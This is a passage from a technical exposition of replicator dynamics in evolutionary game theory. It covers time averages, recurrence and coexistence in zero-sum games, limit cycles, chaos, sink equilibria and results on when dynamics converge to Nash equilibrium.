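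Under the replicator equation, a strategy can recover from any positive share, but in a finite population it is gone once its last user dies or switches. Topaz reports that May and Leonard themselves noted that if their model counted whole individuals, one species would take over after a few cycles and the other two would go extinct. Making the population larger delays this only slightly. In Topaz's simulations, which started near the unstable equilibrium, the median time until the first strategy disappeared was 28 time units in a population of 1,000 and 66 in a population of 100,000.

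The equation therefore predicts the first few turns of an outward spiral well, including the order in which the strategies take over. Its prediction of endless cycles with ever longer stays applies only to an infinite population. Mutation or migration can keep a finite population cycling by reintroducing rare strategies, but this also keeps the stays from growing without limit.

### Averages over time

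When a population keeps moving, one can still ask what its average composition is over a long period. Let z_i be the average share of strategy i from time 0 to time T, and let m̄ be the average over that period of the population's mean payoff. Integrating the growth rate of log x_i and dividing by T gives

(log x_i(T) − log x_i(0))/T = (Az)_i − m̄.

The right-hand side has this simple form because payoffs are linear in the shares, so a strategy's average payoff over time equals its payoff against the average population.

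Suppose every share stays above some fixed positive level. The logarithms on the left are then bounded, so dividing them by T makes the left side go to zero as T grows. In the long run, all strategies earn the same payoff against the average population, which defines an equilibrium with every strategy present. If there is only one such equilibrium, the time average converges to it, even if the population itself never does. By the same equation, the time average of the mean payoff converges to the mean payoff at that equilibrium.

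This applies to rock-paper-scissors with w = l. Each path returns to its starting point, so the left side is zero after every full turn, and the average is exactly one third of each strategy.

Hofbauer and Sigmund call a game permanent if there is one positive level that every strategy's share eventually stays above, whatever mixture of all the strategies the population starts from. A permanent population can recover from small, rare shocks. They show that a game is permanent if some fixed mixture of all the strategies earns more than the mean payoff at every rest point on the boundary. In rock-paper-scissors these rest points are the three corners, where the mean payoff is zero and the even mix earns (w − l)/3. The game is therefore permanent when w exceeds l.

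The dynamics aren't permanent when w = l, because paths that start closer to the edge have a lower minimum share. Without shocks, all these paths have the same average shares over time. Repeated shocks could move the population from ring to ring until it lost a strategy.

Hofbauer and Sigmund extend the result to longer loops, in which each strategy gains only against the one before it. Such a game is permanent exactly when it has a rest point where every strategy is present and the mean payoff is positive. In a permanent game with four or more strategies, the population may keep oscillating, but its time average still converges to that rest point.

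### Why the average fails to settle on the outward spiral

When l exceeds w, the shares have no positive lower bound. Near a corner, the logarithm of a shrinking share falls in proportion to time. The latest stay near a corner takes up a large fraction of the total time T, so dividing by T doesn't make the left side tend to zero.

With l = 2w, each stay is twice as long as the one before. At the end of a long stay at rock, that stay makes up about half of the total time, the scissors stay before it a quarter and the paper stay before that an eighth. Adding the earlier visits to each corner gives a time average of 4/7 rock, 2/7 scissors and 1/7 paper. During the next stay, the average moves in a straight line toward the paper corner, reaching 4/7 paper, 2/7 rock and 1/7 scissors by the end. The average travels around a triangle inside the simplex forever, and each circuit takes eight times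 as long as the last.

Viossat (2012) reports in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* that, for general payoffs w and l, the shares at the corners of this triangle are in the ratio l² : lw : w². Game theorists call it the Shapley triangle, and it also appears under another updating rule. Gaunersdorfer shows in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* that time averages near attracting heteroclinic cycles in general do not converge and approach the boundary of a polygon.

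### What an observer of averages would miss

When w = l, the size of the swings cannot be worked out from the average composition. A population resting at the even mix has the same average as one whose shares swing between 12.6% and 60%. A population that starts with 98% rock and 1% each of paper and scissors also has this average, and each of its shares falls to 0.04% once per cycle. These populations face very different risks from a chance event that removes a few individuals.

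Average payoffs over a full cycle also don't show the selection that keeps the population moving. With w = l = 1, each strategy's average is zero, but when rock has 60% of the population and the others have 20% each, paper earns 0.4 and scissors loses 0.4.

On the outward spiral, the average depends on when the observer stops. If a loss subtracts only 10% more than a win adds, the triangle's corners are at about 37%, 33% and 30%, and an observer could easily think the average had settled at the even mix. If a loss subtracts ten times as much as a win adds, then at the end of each long stay near one strategy, that strategy makes up about 90% of the average.

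Using the equilibrium in place of the average can also lead to the wrong prediction that a new strategy can't invade. Suppose w = 1 and l = 2, and a rare fourth strategy earns 2 against scissors and −2 against rock or paper. At the even mix it earns −2/3, less than the mean payoff of −1/3, so its share would shrink there. But by the end of a long stay at scissors, the population has spent about 4/7 of its time there. The newcomer's average payoff up to that point is 2 × 4/7 − 2 × 3/7 = 2/7, while the average of the mean payoff is close to zero. Its share has therefore grown overall, and by a larger factor after each such stay, so it can't remain rare.

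Viossat uses a strategy with these payoffs in a seven-strategy game. The game's only Nash equilibrium is an even mix of three of the strategies, but all three die out from almost every starting state.

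## Zero-sum games with any number of strategies

In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, the product of the three strategies' shares stays constant. A similar conservation law holds in every other symmetric zero-sum game that has an equilibrium with all its strategies present, but many zero-sum games have no such equilibrium. With four or more strategies, this law alone no longer determines the path the shares follow.

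### The conserved quantity

When a_ij = −a_ji, the mean payoff is zero and the replicator equation shortens to

dx_i/dt = x_i (Ax)_i.

Suppose p is an equilibrium with every strategy present. Every strategy then earns zero against p, so Ap = 0. The weighted sum of logarithms from the proof that an ESS attracts, now with p as the weights, changes at the rate

d/dt (p_1 log x_1 + … + p_n log x_n) = p'Ax = −x'Ap = 0.

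The divergence D(p‖x) therefore stays constant too, so a population that starts away from p can never settle there.

The population can't lose a strategy either. No term in the sum is positive, so no single term can be lower than the total. If the sum starts at −C, x_i is at least e^(−C/p_i) at all times. This bound is loose. For the rock-paper-scissors population that started with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, it gives 2.4%, while the lowest share was 12.6%.

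The mathematicians Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert established this law for evolutionary games in 1984. With three strategies, it confines the population to a closed curve. With four, the states form a tetrahedron and the law confines the population to a surface around p. Each further strategy adds a dimension to that surface. The law rules out convergence and extinction, but it doesn't show whether the population ever returns to its starting state.

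### Poincaré recurrence

Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that from almost every starting state, the population returns arbitrarily close to that state infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who discovered it while studying how three bodies move under gravity. The proof has four steps.

1. Replace the shares with the log-ratios y_i = log(x_i/x_n), for i from 1 to n − 1. This stretches the simplex into an unbounded space whose edges are infinitely far away.

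2. Take a small block of starting states and follow all of them. The block may stretch and bend, but in the new coordinates its volume stays the same. At each state, the relative growth rate of volume works out to a_11 x_1 + … + a_nn x_n − x'Ax. In a zero-sum game the diagonal entries and the mean payoff are all zero.

3. The conserved quantity keeps each path away from the edges, so in the new coordinates the moving block stays inside a bounded region.

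4. Look at the block after times T, 2T, 3T and so on. These images all have the same volume, and the region has room for only so many of them without overlap. Two must therefore overlap, say those at 5T and 8T. Running both back by 5T shows that the image at 3T overlaps the original block, so some states have returned to it. The same argument applies to any part of the block that has volume, so the states that never return have no volume in total.

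In Boone and Piliouras's illustration for rock-paper-scissors, a square of starting states turns into a long, thin spiral because different rings have different periods, but its area doesn't change.

An earlier recurrence theorem covered zero-sum games between two separate populations. A single population corresponds to a pair of populations that always have the same shares. Such pairs have zero volume in the set of all pairs, so a theorem about almost all pairs need not apply to any of them. Boone and Piliouras prove recurrence for a single population. They also prove a converse to the second step: if the replicator equation preserves volume in these coordinates throughout some region, however small, the game is zero-sum apart from column constants.

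Recurrence can persist even when the payoffs change. *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (Mai, Panageas and colleagues, 2017) models an environment that favours rare species. The payoff matrix is a weighted average of several zero-sum matrices, each of which gives one species a bonus of size μ, and the weights follow a replicator equation of their own. The sum of the logarithms of the shares plus μ times the sum of the logarithms of the weights stays constant, and the shares and weights together recur, so the population does not settle at an even mixture even though rare species are favoured.

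The theorem gives no return time, which can be very long when there are many strategies. It also does not show that a path ever closes exactly.

### Extinction without a full equilibrium

If no equilibrium contains every strategy, some strategies die out. A theorem from linear programming guarantees that every symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium c against which each absent strategy earns strictly less than zero. Knebel, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary games of condensates in coupled birth-death processes*, use it to determine which strategies survive. Weighting the logarithms by c instead of p gives

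d/dt Σ c_i log x_i = −x'Ac = Σ |(Ac)_i| x_i,

where the last sum covers only the strategies absent from c. It is positive as long as any of them remains, so the divergence D(c‖x) falls. But a divergence can't fall below zero, so the absent strategies' shares, added up over all time, have a finite total. Their shares must therefore go to zero. The strategies in c all survive, because D would become infinite if one of them vanished.

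Unlike in the stag hunt, the starting state doesn't affect which strategies survive, but it does affect how the survivors' shares change afterwards. Boone and Piliouras take rock-paper-scissors with wins and losses of 1 and add a strategy called Fork, which loses by 10 to each of the other three. Fork always vanishes, and the only equilibrium is the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

If all four strategies start at 25%, rock, paper and scissors gain equally from Fork's losses, so the population converges to an even mixture of the three. If the shares start at 3/16 rock, 5/16 paper, 1/4 scissors and 1/4 Fork, the shares of the three surviving strategies cycle forever. In both cases, Fork's extinction lowers the divergence by log(4/3), or 0.2877. The first population starts with exactly that divergence, so it falls to zero, while the second starts at 0.3092 and has 0.0215 left.

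Akin and Losert already knew that strategies that appear in no equilibrium vanish. Together with the recurrence result, this means that a symmetric zero-sum game is recurrent if it has an equilibrium that includes every strategy, and otherwise loses at least one strategy.

### Odd and even numbers of strategies

An equilibrium with every strategy present requires a nonzero p with Ap = 0, so the determinant of A must be zero. Swapping the rows and columns of a matrix leaves its determinant unchanged. In a zero-sum game, this swap also reverses the sign of every entry, which multiplies the determinant by (−1)^n. Therefore

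det A = (−1)^n det A.

If n is odd, the determinant has to be zero. If n is even, the equation imposes no condition, and the determinant is the square of an expression in the payoffs. For two strategies it is a_12², which is zero only if they tie. For four it is

det A = (a_12 a_34 − a_13 a_24 + a_14 a_23)².

This is zero only if the margins balance exactly. With generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without such coincidences, at least one strategy always dies out if the starting number is even. The survivors have an equilibrium among themselves, so the same argument applies to them, and their number must be odd. If there are four strategies, for example, either one or three survive. In large games where every pair has a random margin, Knebel and colleagues find that about half the strategies survive on average.

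An odd number of strategies doesn't guarantee that all of them survive, because the solution of Ap = 0 may have entries of both signs. Geiger, Knebel and Frey (2018), in *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation*, look for patterns of wins and losses that ensure coexistence whatever the margins. One such pattern is a loop with an odd number of strategies, in which each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. In an even loop, coexistence requires the product of every second margin to equal the product of the others.

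Adding one more contest to a loop of five can spoil this guarantee. Suppose 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 4 beats 3, 5 beats 4 and 1 beats 5. If strategies 2 and 4 no longer tie, the equilibrium share of strategy 3 is proportional to

a_21 a_54 + a_15 a_24.

When 2 beats 4, this expression is positive for all margins and all five strategies still coexist. When 4 beats 2, a_24 is negative, and if 4 wins by a large enough margin, the expression becomes negative and the equilibrium no longer exists. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where each of five strategies beats two others, all survive if the margins are equal, but Geiger and colleagues give other margins for which two die out. They searched patterns with up to nine strategies and found none with an even number of strategies that guarantees coexistence.

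### Four strategies

Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026) settle the case of four strategies in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*. Unless all pairs tie, the four strategies coexist exactly when det A is zero and there is a loop in the graph that has an arrow from each strategy to every strategy that beats it.

If three of the strategies form a loop, they have an equilibrium mixture of their own, and the determinant is zero exactly when the fourth strategy earns zero against that mixture. If the fourth earns more, it spreads and at least one of the others vanishes. If it earns less, it vanishes. To earn exactly zero, it must either tie with all three or beat at least one and lose to at least one. Counting the possible arrangements, and adding the case in which the only loop has four members, gives five types of graph.

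| Loops in the graph | Tied pairs | Where the line of equilibria ends |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three strategies, one of four | 0 | On two faces |
| Two of three | 1 | On two faces |
| One of three, one of four | 1 | On a face and an edge |
| One of three | 3 | On a face and at a corner |
| One of four | 2 | On two opposite edges |

The equilibria form a line segment through the tetrahedron, and each point on it gives a different conserved quantity. Two of these quantities determine the path, because each confines the population to a surface around the segment and the two surfaces meet in closed curves. Every path that starts with all four strategies present, but not at an equilibrium, is therefore periodic. A small disturbance moves the population to a nearby closed curve. The older conservation law and recurrence together implied only that the population would return close to its starting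 state.

The following game adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors.

| Payoff to | against rock | against paper | against scissors | against the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The determinant is ((−1)(1) − (1)(1) + (−2)(−1))² = 0. Apart from the usual loop, the fourth strategy beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats the fourth. These two loops have the equilibria (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 0, 1/2, 1/4), and every mixture between them is also an equilibrium. Using them as weights shows that two products stay constant:

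x_1 x_2 x_3 and x_1 x_3² x_4.

In a population that starts with 25% of each strategy, these products are 1/64 and 1/256. Rock declines first and reaches its low of 12.5% when paper has 25%, scissors 50% and the fourth strategy 12.5%, a state with the same two products. The fourth strategy falls from 25% to about 4%, while rock recovers and peaks at just over 51%. After about 10 units of time, the population returns to equal shares. The average over a full cycle is roughly 29% rock, 17% paper, 41% scissors and 12% for the fourth strategy, which is one of the equilibria on the segment. A different start would generally give a different average.

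This coexistence depends on an exact balance. If the fourth strategy beats rock by 2.1 instead of 2, paper dies out, its share halving about every 28 units of time on average. If the margin is 1.9, the fourth strategy dies out instead, its share halving about every 21 units. Over a few turns, an observer could hardly distinguish these slow extinctions from coexistence.

The rules of some games guarantee the balance. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If players can have either role, a strategy specifies a choice for each, so there are four strategies. They form a loop, and their payoff matrix has a determinant of zero.

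### Reading the attractor from the graph

In the last example, a small change in one payoff changed which strategies survived. Biggar and Shames (2023) prove in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* that a coarser prediction, the attractor, depends only on the graph of which strategies beat which. An attractor is a smallest set of states that the population never leaves once inside and that all nearby states approach at a common pace.

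Arrows run from losers to winners, and a tie counts as an arrow in both directions. Following the arrows eventually leads into a group of strategies, H, that has no arrows out. Each member of H can be reached from any other by following arrows, and each beats every strategy outside H. Biggar and Shames prove that the game has a single attractor, which consists of all populations that use only strategies in H.

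For symmetric games the proof is short. When two members of H meet, one gains what the other loses, so these contests don't affect their total share x_H. What remains is

dx_H/dt = Σ x_h x_q a_hq,

where h runs over the strategies in H and q over those outside. Every a_hq is positive, so the total share rises until the outsiders are gone. If m is the smallest of these margins, the total share grows at a rate of at least m x_H (1 − x_H), and it takes at most 9.2/m units of time to go from 1% to 99%.

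In the game with rock, paper, scissors and the fourth strategy, arrows connect all four, so the attractor is the whole tetrahedron whether the fourth beats rock by 1.9, 2 or 2.1. At 2.1, paper eventually dies out in every population with all four strategies. The face without paper still isn't an attractor, because states with almost no paper can lead far away from it first. For example, if nearly everyone plays rock, a tiny share plays paper, and the fourth strategy is far rarer still, paper takes over most of the population before its long decline.

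The result is thus more robust than the older theory but less detailed. Calculating the survivors from payoffs gives a more precise answer if the payoffs are accurate and nothing disturbs the population. If small errors keep disturbing it, the larger set is more relevant, since Biggar and Shames show that arbitrarily small nudges can move a population between any two states of the attractor. Their theorem also covers zero-sum games between two separate populations, although the proof for that case is harder.

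### The dynamics as coupled oscillators

Every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies is a sum of disc games, so one can also follow the population in disc-game coordinates. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that in these coordinates the replicator equation becomes a system of coupled oscillators of the kind physicists use to model pendulums and planets.

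The four-strategy example needs only one disc game. Place rock at (1, 0), paper at (0, −1), scissors at (−1, 1) and the fourth strategy at (1, −2). If strategy i is at (u_i, v_i), the payoffs in the table are a_ij = u_i v_j − v_i u_j. A strategy's growth rate therefore depends on the rest of the population only through the average point (ū, v̄):

d log x_i/dt = u_i v̄ − v_i ū.

So it's enough to keep two running totals, θ and φ, which start at zero and change at the rates v̄ and −ū. The shares at any time are

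x_i = x_i(0) e^(u_i θ + v_i φ).

Let E(θ, φ) be the sum of these expressions over all strategies. Differentiating it gives

dθ/dt = ∂E/∂φ and dφ/dt = −∂E/∂θ.

These are Hamilton's equations from mechanics, with θ as position, φ as momentum and E as energy. Conservation of energy here means that the shares always add up to one. The four points surround the origin, so E is shaped like a bowl, and a path of constant energy is a closed loop around the bowl. This is a second explanation of why the four-strategy paths are periodic, and it works for any number of strategies that fit into a single disc game. If the points don't surround the origin, no equilibrium contains every strategy, and the totals go to infinity as strategies vanish.

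A game that needs several disc games has a pair of totals for each. Each pair acts as an oscillator, and the oscillators affect one another because they share one energy function. A game with five strategies and generic payoffs needs two disc games, so its motion may never repeat exactly. Knebel and colleagues observe periodic, quasiperiodic and non-periodic oscillations among surviving strategies.

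The oscillator form gives equations of motion, which the older conservation law does not. The number of equations depends on how many disc games the payoffs require, not on the number of strategies. If the payoffs among a thousand types fit one disc game, two totals still describe the whole population. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues extend this to a continuous range of types. The population's average point moves in the direction that would best improve its payoff against itself, adjusted for the variances and covariances of the coordinates. This has the same form as adaptive dynamics, a standard model of gradual evolution. Some games with a continuous range of types need infinitely many disc games, so a finite number gives only an approximation.

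## Limit cycles, chaos and the limits of prediction with four or more strategies

The closed paths of zero-sum games come in continuous families, so a small disturbance permanently moves the population to a neighbouring path. A limit cycle is an isolated closed path, and if it is stable, the population returns to it after a small disturbance. The replicator equation has no limit cycles with three strategies, but it can have them with four. Four strategies also make chaos possible, in which the population never repeats itself and tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially.

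### Translating games into ecology

A translation into ecology helps to explain why the fourth strategy matters. For m species with numbers y_1, …, y_m and intrinsic growth rates r_i, where b_ij is the effect of species j on species i, the Lotka-Volterra equations are

dy_i/dt = y_i (r_i + b_i1 y_1 + … + b_im y_m).

To put a game with n strategies into this form, compare every strategy with the last one by setting y_i = x_i/x_n. The ratio of two shares grows at a per-head rate equal to the payoff gap, so

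dy_i/dt = y_i ((Ax)_i − (Ax)_n) = x_n y_i ((a_in − a_nn) + Σ (a_ij − a_nj) y_j),

where the sum runs over the first n − 1 strategies. The factor x_n is the same for every i, so it changes the speed but not the path. What remains is a Lotka-Volterra system of n − 1 species with

r_i = a_in − a_nn and b_ij = a_ij − a_nj.

The inverse map is x_n = 1/(1 + y_1 + … + y_{n−1}) and x_i = y_i x_n. The resulting payoff matrix has rows (b_i1, …, b_i,n−1, r_i) and a last row of zeros.

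In the Hawk-Dove game, with Doves as the last strategy, y is the number of Hawks per Dove, r is 2 − 1 = 1 and b is −1 − 0 = −1. So, apart from the speed factor, dy/dt = y(1 − y). This is logistic growth, the standard model of a single species with limited resources, and y levels off at one Hawk per Dove.

Josef Hofbauer published this translation in 1981. Any result about the paths of n − 1 species, though not about their timing, carries over to games with n strategies. Because each species corresponds to a ratio of two strategies' shares rather than to a single share, May and Leonard's model of three competing species corresponds to a game with four strategies, not to rock-paper-scissors.

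### Why three strategies are not enough

With three strategies, the population state is a point in a triangle. The current state determines where the population goes next, so two paths can never cross. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a path in two dimensions can only approach a rest point, a cycle or some combination of the two, such as a heteroclinic cycle, so chaos is impossible. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the benign case.

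It doesn't rule out limit cycles, which require a separate argument. Translate the game into two species and measure areas in the plane of y_1 and y_2 with the weight y_1^(α−1) y_2^(β−1), choosing α and β so that

α b_11 + β b_21 = −b_11 and α b_12 + β b_22 = −b_22.

The weighted area of any patch of states then changes by a factor of e^(δt), where δ = α r_1 + β r_2 is the same everywhere. The motion maps the region inside a closed path onto itself, so the region's weighted area can't change and δ must be zero. The motion therefore preserves weighted area everywhere, which in two dimensions implies a conserved quantity whose level curves are the paths. The neighbours of a closed path are then closed too, so the path isn't isolated. (If no such α and β exist because b_11 b_22 = b_12 b_21, there are no closed paths.) In rock-paper-scissors, δ has the same sign as l − w, which is why closed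 paths appear only when wins and losses are equal.

With four strategies, the state moves in three dimensions, so paths can pass over and under one another, and a closed path no longer encloses a region whose volume we can track.

### A stable cycle

Chakraborty and colleagues found the following game by trial and error.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
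| Strategy 1 | −0.022 | −0.829 | −0.505 | 5.5 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.45 | −0.211 | 1.325 | −1.531 |
| Strategy 3 | 1.295 | −0.008 | −0.326 | −0.96 |
| Strategy 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

The game's only equilibrium with all four strategies has shares of about 26%, 41%, 22% and 11%. Linearizing the replicator equation there shows that small disturbances spiral outward. Each turn takes roughly 17 units of time, during which the disturbance grows by about 20%. In the simulations, nearby paths approach a closed loop around the equilibrium. The average composition over one lap of the loop is exactly the equilibrium, as on the closed paths of rock-paper-scissors.

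Chakraborty and colleagues use the game to illustrate an ESS-like condition for cycles. Let z(t) be a cycle with period τ, let x(t) be a nearby path, and let x̄(t) be the average of that path over the preceding τ units of time. The cycle is an oscillatory ESS if, for every such path,

∫ z(t)'A x̄(t) dt > ∫ x(t)'A x̄(t) dt,

where both integrals run over one period. This is the ESS condition z'Ax > x'Ax with payoffs averaged over a lap, so the residents may do worse than the invaders at some moments as long as they do better over the whole lap. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a cycle that meets the condition is stable, and that if it uses every strategy, the game generally has no ESS.

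The strict inequality in the condition holds only if a time-shifted copy of a cycle counts as the same cycle, because a population that follows the cycle slightly ahead of the residents earns exactly as much as they do. The proof, which has the population return to a fixed point on the cycle, must also allow for this shift. Stability can then only mean that a disturbed population returns to the cycle, not that it recovers its original timing.

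A cycle can be stable without meeting the condition, just as a rest point can be stable without being an ESS. Changing only the payoffs against strategy 3 produces a game with such a cycle. The condition is also harder to use than the ordinary ESS condition, which one can check from the payoffs, because one first has to find the cycle numerically.

### A chaotic game

Sandholm gives a four-strategy game in which the population never settles into a cycle.

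| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −12 | 0 | 22 |
| Strategy 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Strategy 3 | −21 | −4 | 0 | 35 |
| Strategy 4 | 10 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Each row of the payoff matrix adds up to 10, so the even mixture is an equilibrium. Near it, disturbances in one direction die out quickly, while those in the other two spiral outward and roughly triple with each turn, which takes about 3.2 units of time. Sandholm's simulation starts with the four strategies at 24%, 26%, 25% and 25% of the population. The population circles the equilibrium, and strategy 3 almost disappears once per circuit. Its share then sometimes recovers to more than 60%, sometimes stays below 40%, and sometimes peaks in between. Knowing the path so far only approximately isn't enough to predict which will happen next.

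In 1992 the philosopher Brian Skyrms concluded from games like this one that equilibrium is no longer the central explanatory concept once one takes the dynamics seriously. Classical game theory defines equilibrium but doesn't explain how players get there, so an equilibrium can explain behaviour only if some process leads to it. With a chaotic attractor, the process is simple and deterministic but never leads to an equilibrium.

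How widely this conclusion applies depends on how common chaos is. In *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013) simulated the evolution of a species with many traits that jointly determine how its members compete. They drew the interactions between traits at random, 50 times for most numbers of traits. Chaos appeared in a significant fraction of cases at about 15 traits, became the usual outcome at about 35 and was almost universal above 75. They conclude that the state of such a population can't be understood as the result of equilibrium or optimisation, even though selection alone produced it. But their model follows the average traits of a species, not the shares of fixed strategies, and real traits need not interact at random. Their results make Skyrms's worry more plausible but don't show how often the replicator equation itself is chaotic.

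One reply to Skyrms is that equilibrium still explains the long-run averages in a chaotic population. The averaging argument from rock-paper-scissors requires only that every strategy's share stay above some positive level. If that holds in Sandholm's game, each strategy's share averages exactly 25% in the long run and the mean payoff averages 2.5, just as at the equilibrium, and we can find these averages without calculating the path. But the equilibrium doesn't explain the size or timing of the swings, so Skyrms is right about everything except the averages.

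### Following the arrows

Even when the path can't be predicted, the preference graph may help predict which set of states it ends up in. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) defines this graph for games in which each player has their own set of strategies. Each node is a combination of one strategy per player. An arrow connects two combinations that differ in only one player's choice and points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations that can all be reached from one another by following arrows and that no arrow leaves.

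In the stag hunt, arrows run from the two mismatched combinations to "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare", so each of these two is a sink equilibrium by itself. In matching pennies, one player always wants to switch, and the four combinations form a single loop. The arrows depend only on which payoffs are larger, so small errors in the payoffs don't usually change the graph.

Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that, under the replicator equation with a separate population for each player, every attractor contains a sink equilibrium and all the mixed states that involve only its combinations. The number of attractors is therefore finite. The proof uses the fact that the dynamics with separate populations preserve volume in suitable coordinates, so they have no attractor made up entirely of fully mixed states. A single population can have one, and both rock-paper-scissors with w > l and the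 four-strategy game with the stable cycle have an attractor that contains no pure state.

Biggar and Shames also conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) refutes this. Its simplest counterexample contains a smaller game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. A player gains 1 by switching from 0 to 1 if the other two have made the same choice, and loses 1 if they differ. When everyone plays 0, any of the three would gain by switching. But after one has switched, no player gains by switching, so no chain of profitable single switches leads from all 0 to all 1.

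Mixed populations can get there by moving together. If a share w of each population plays 1, then

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so the share rises from near 0 toward one half, and an arbitrarily small push past one half sends it on to 1. In the full game, with its further strategies, "all 0" and "all 1" belong to different sink equilibria. Any attractor that contains "all 0" must also contain "all 1", so the two sink equilibria share one attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou also construct a two-player counterexample, using a longer chain of paths.

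The match between sink equilibria and attractors does hold for some two-player games. It can fail where a sink equilibrium contains exactly three of the four strategy combinations in a two-by-two part of the game. Within those four, each player would gain or lose something by switching away from the combination diagonally opposite the missing one. If the two players' gains add up to less than zero in every such case, the sink equilibrium and its mixtures form an attractor. Zero-sum and potential games meet this condition.

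### Loops that keep slowing down

The simplest sink equilibria without a resting state are loops. In a three-by-three game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, every chain of arrows leads to a loop of six combinations. Under the replicator equation, the populations approach this loop and stay near each combination for longer and longer, as happens with the heteroclinic cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

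Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for whether such a loop is stable. They call the loops limit cycles, although no two laps take the same time. They start with the best-response dynamics, in which each population moves toward its currently best strategy. During each stay near a combination, every strategy accumulates payoff at a constant rate, so the totals at the end of the stay can be calculated by applying a matrix to those at the beginning. Multiplying the matrices for all the stays gives a single matrix for the whole lap.

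The loop is stable if this matrix has a real eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, and if the corresponding eigenvector describes a lap that visits the combinations in the right order and spends a positive time at each. This eigenvalue is then greater than one, and each lap takes longer than the last by that factor.

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a loop is stable under the replicator equation exactly when it is stable under the best-response dynamics. As the populations approach the loop, each switch takes a smaller fraction of the circuit, and the two dynamics become almost the same. The stability test runs in time polynomial in the loop's length, but it requires a candidate loop.

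A loop that is itself a sink equilibrium is always an attractor, whatever the sizes of the payoff differences, so no calculation is necessary. If the loop has more than four combinations, it also passes the stability test. Loops of four don't pass, because the populations circle on closed paths, as in matching pennies.

### The impossibility theorem

The failures so far concern particular dynamics, but Milionis and colleagues prove that, in one sense, no rule of a much broader class always leads to equilibrium. Their theorem covers every continuous rule in which the current state alone determines the next, so it doesn't apply to rules that use chance or remember past play.

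The theorem defines convergence through chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the population can return to it by following the dynamics for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps between them. Rest points and states on cycles are chain recurrent, and in any dynamics every path eventually approaches the set of chain recurrent states. Milionis and colleagues count a rule as converging to Nash equilibrium if this set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

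They use a symmetric game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Strategy 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The game is degenerate, meaning that some payoffs happen to be tied. If the two players have separate populations, these ties connect the equilibria in a six-sided ring. One side runs from "both play 1" to "one plays 1, the other plays 3", because strategies 1 and 3 do equally well against strategy 1.

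If some rule converged in the required sense, the ring would attract every state. The states of the two populations form a solid four-dimensional body without holes, and the dynamics can't gradually squeeze this body onto a ring without tearing it, just as one can't shrink a disc onto its own rim. Some chain recurrent states must therefore lie outside the ring. The argument doesn't apply to a single population, for which this game has only two equilibria, everyone playing 1 and everyone playing 2.

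Every game has dynamics that converge to Nash equilibria in the everyday sense. One can choose an equilibrium and let every state move straight toward it, stopping if it meets another equilibrium on the way. Milionis and colleagues summarise the result as showing that in some games any dynamics fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, but this is true only under the stricter test. The rule above fails that test because small jumps can carry the populations around the ring to the far side, from which another path crosses back through states that are not equilibria. Those states count as chain recurrent, although no population returns to them without the jumps.

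Milionis and colleagues show that a rule of this kind passes even the strict test in games without degenerate ties. But they recover an impossibility result for approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of the Kohlberg-Mertens game form a thickened ring for ε up to at least 0.09. The ring survives small changes in the payoffs, so for a suitable ε the impossibility result covers a range of games, not just one with exact ties.

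### What it costs to find an equilibrium

Moving straight toward an equilibrium requires knowing where it is. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this is the real obstacle. Suppose an efficient program could calculate the direction of motion at any state. A single use of it gives a line that passes through the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to search a line for equilibria in polynomial time. The program would therefore provide an efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium of any game, and computer scientists believe that none exists. (In technical terms, it would imply that P = PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.)

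They reach similar conclusions for a more elaborate family of rules that divides the states among several equilibria, and for any rule with an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. With either kind of rule, two classes of problems that computer scientists think are different would be equal. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no efficiently computable rule converges in every game, even in the everyday sense, unless P = PPAD.

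The conjecture remains open, because a rule could be easy to calculate at each step and still need exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues also show why the usual kind of proof, which would query the supposed rule at a few states and use the results to locate an equilibrium, is unlikely to work. The rule could return a tiny step for each query, one that could have been calculated without it, and still converge eventually.

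### A fault in the equilibrium or in the dynamics?

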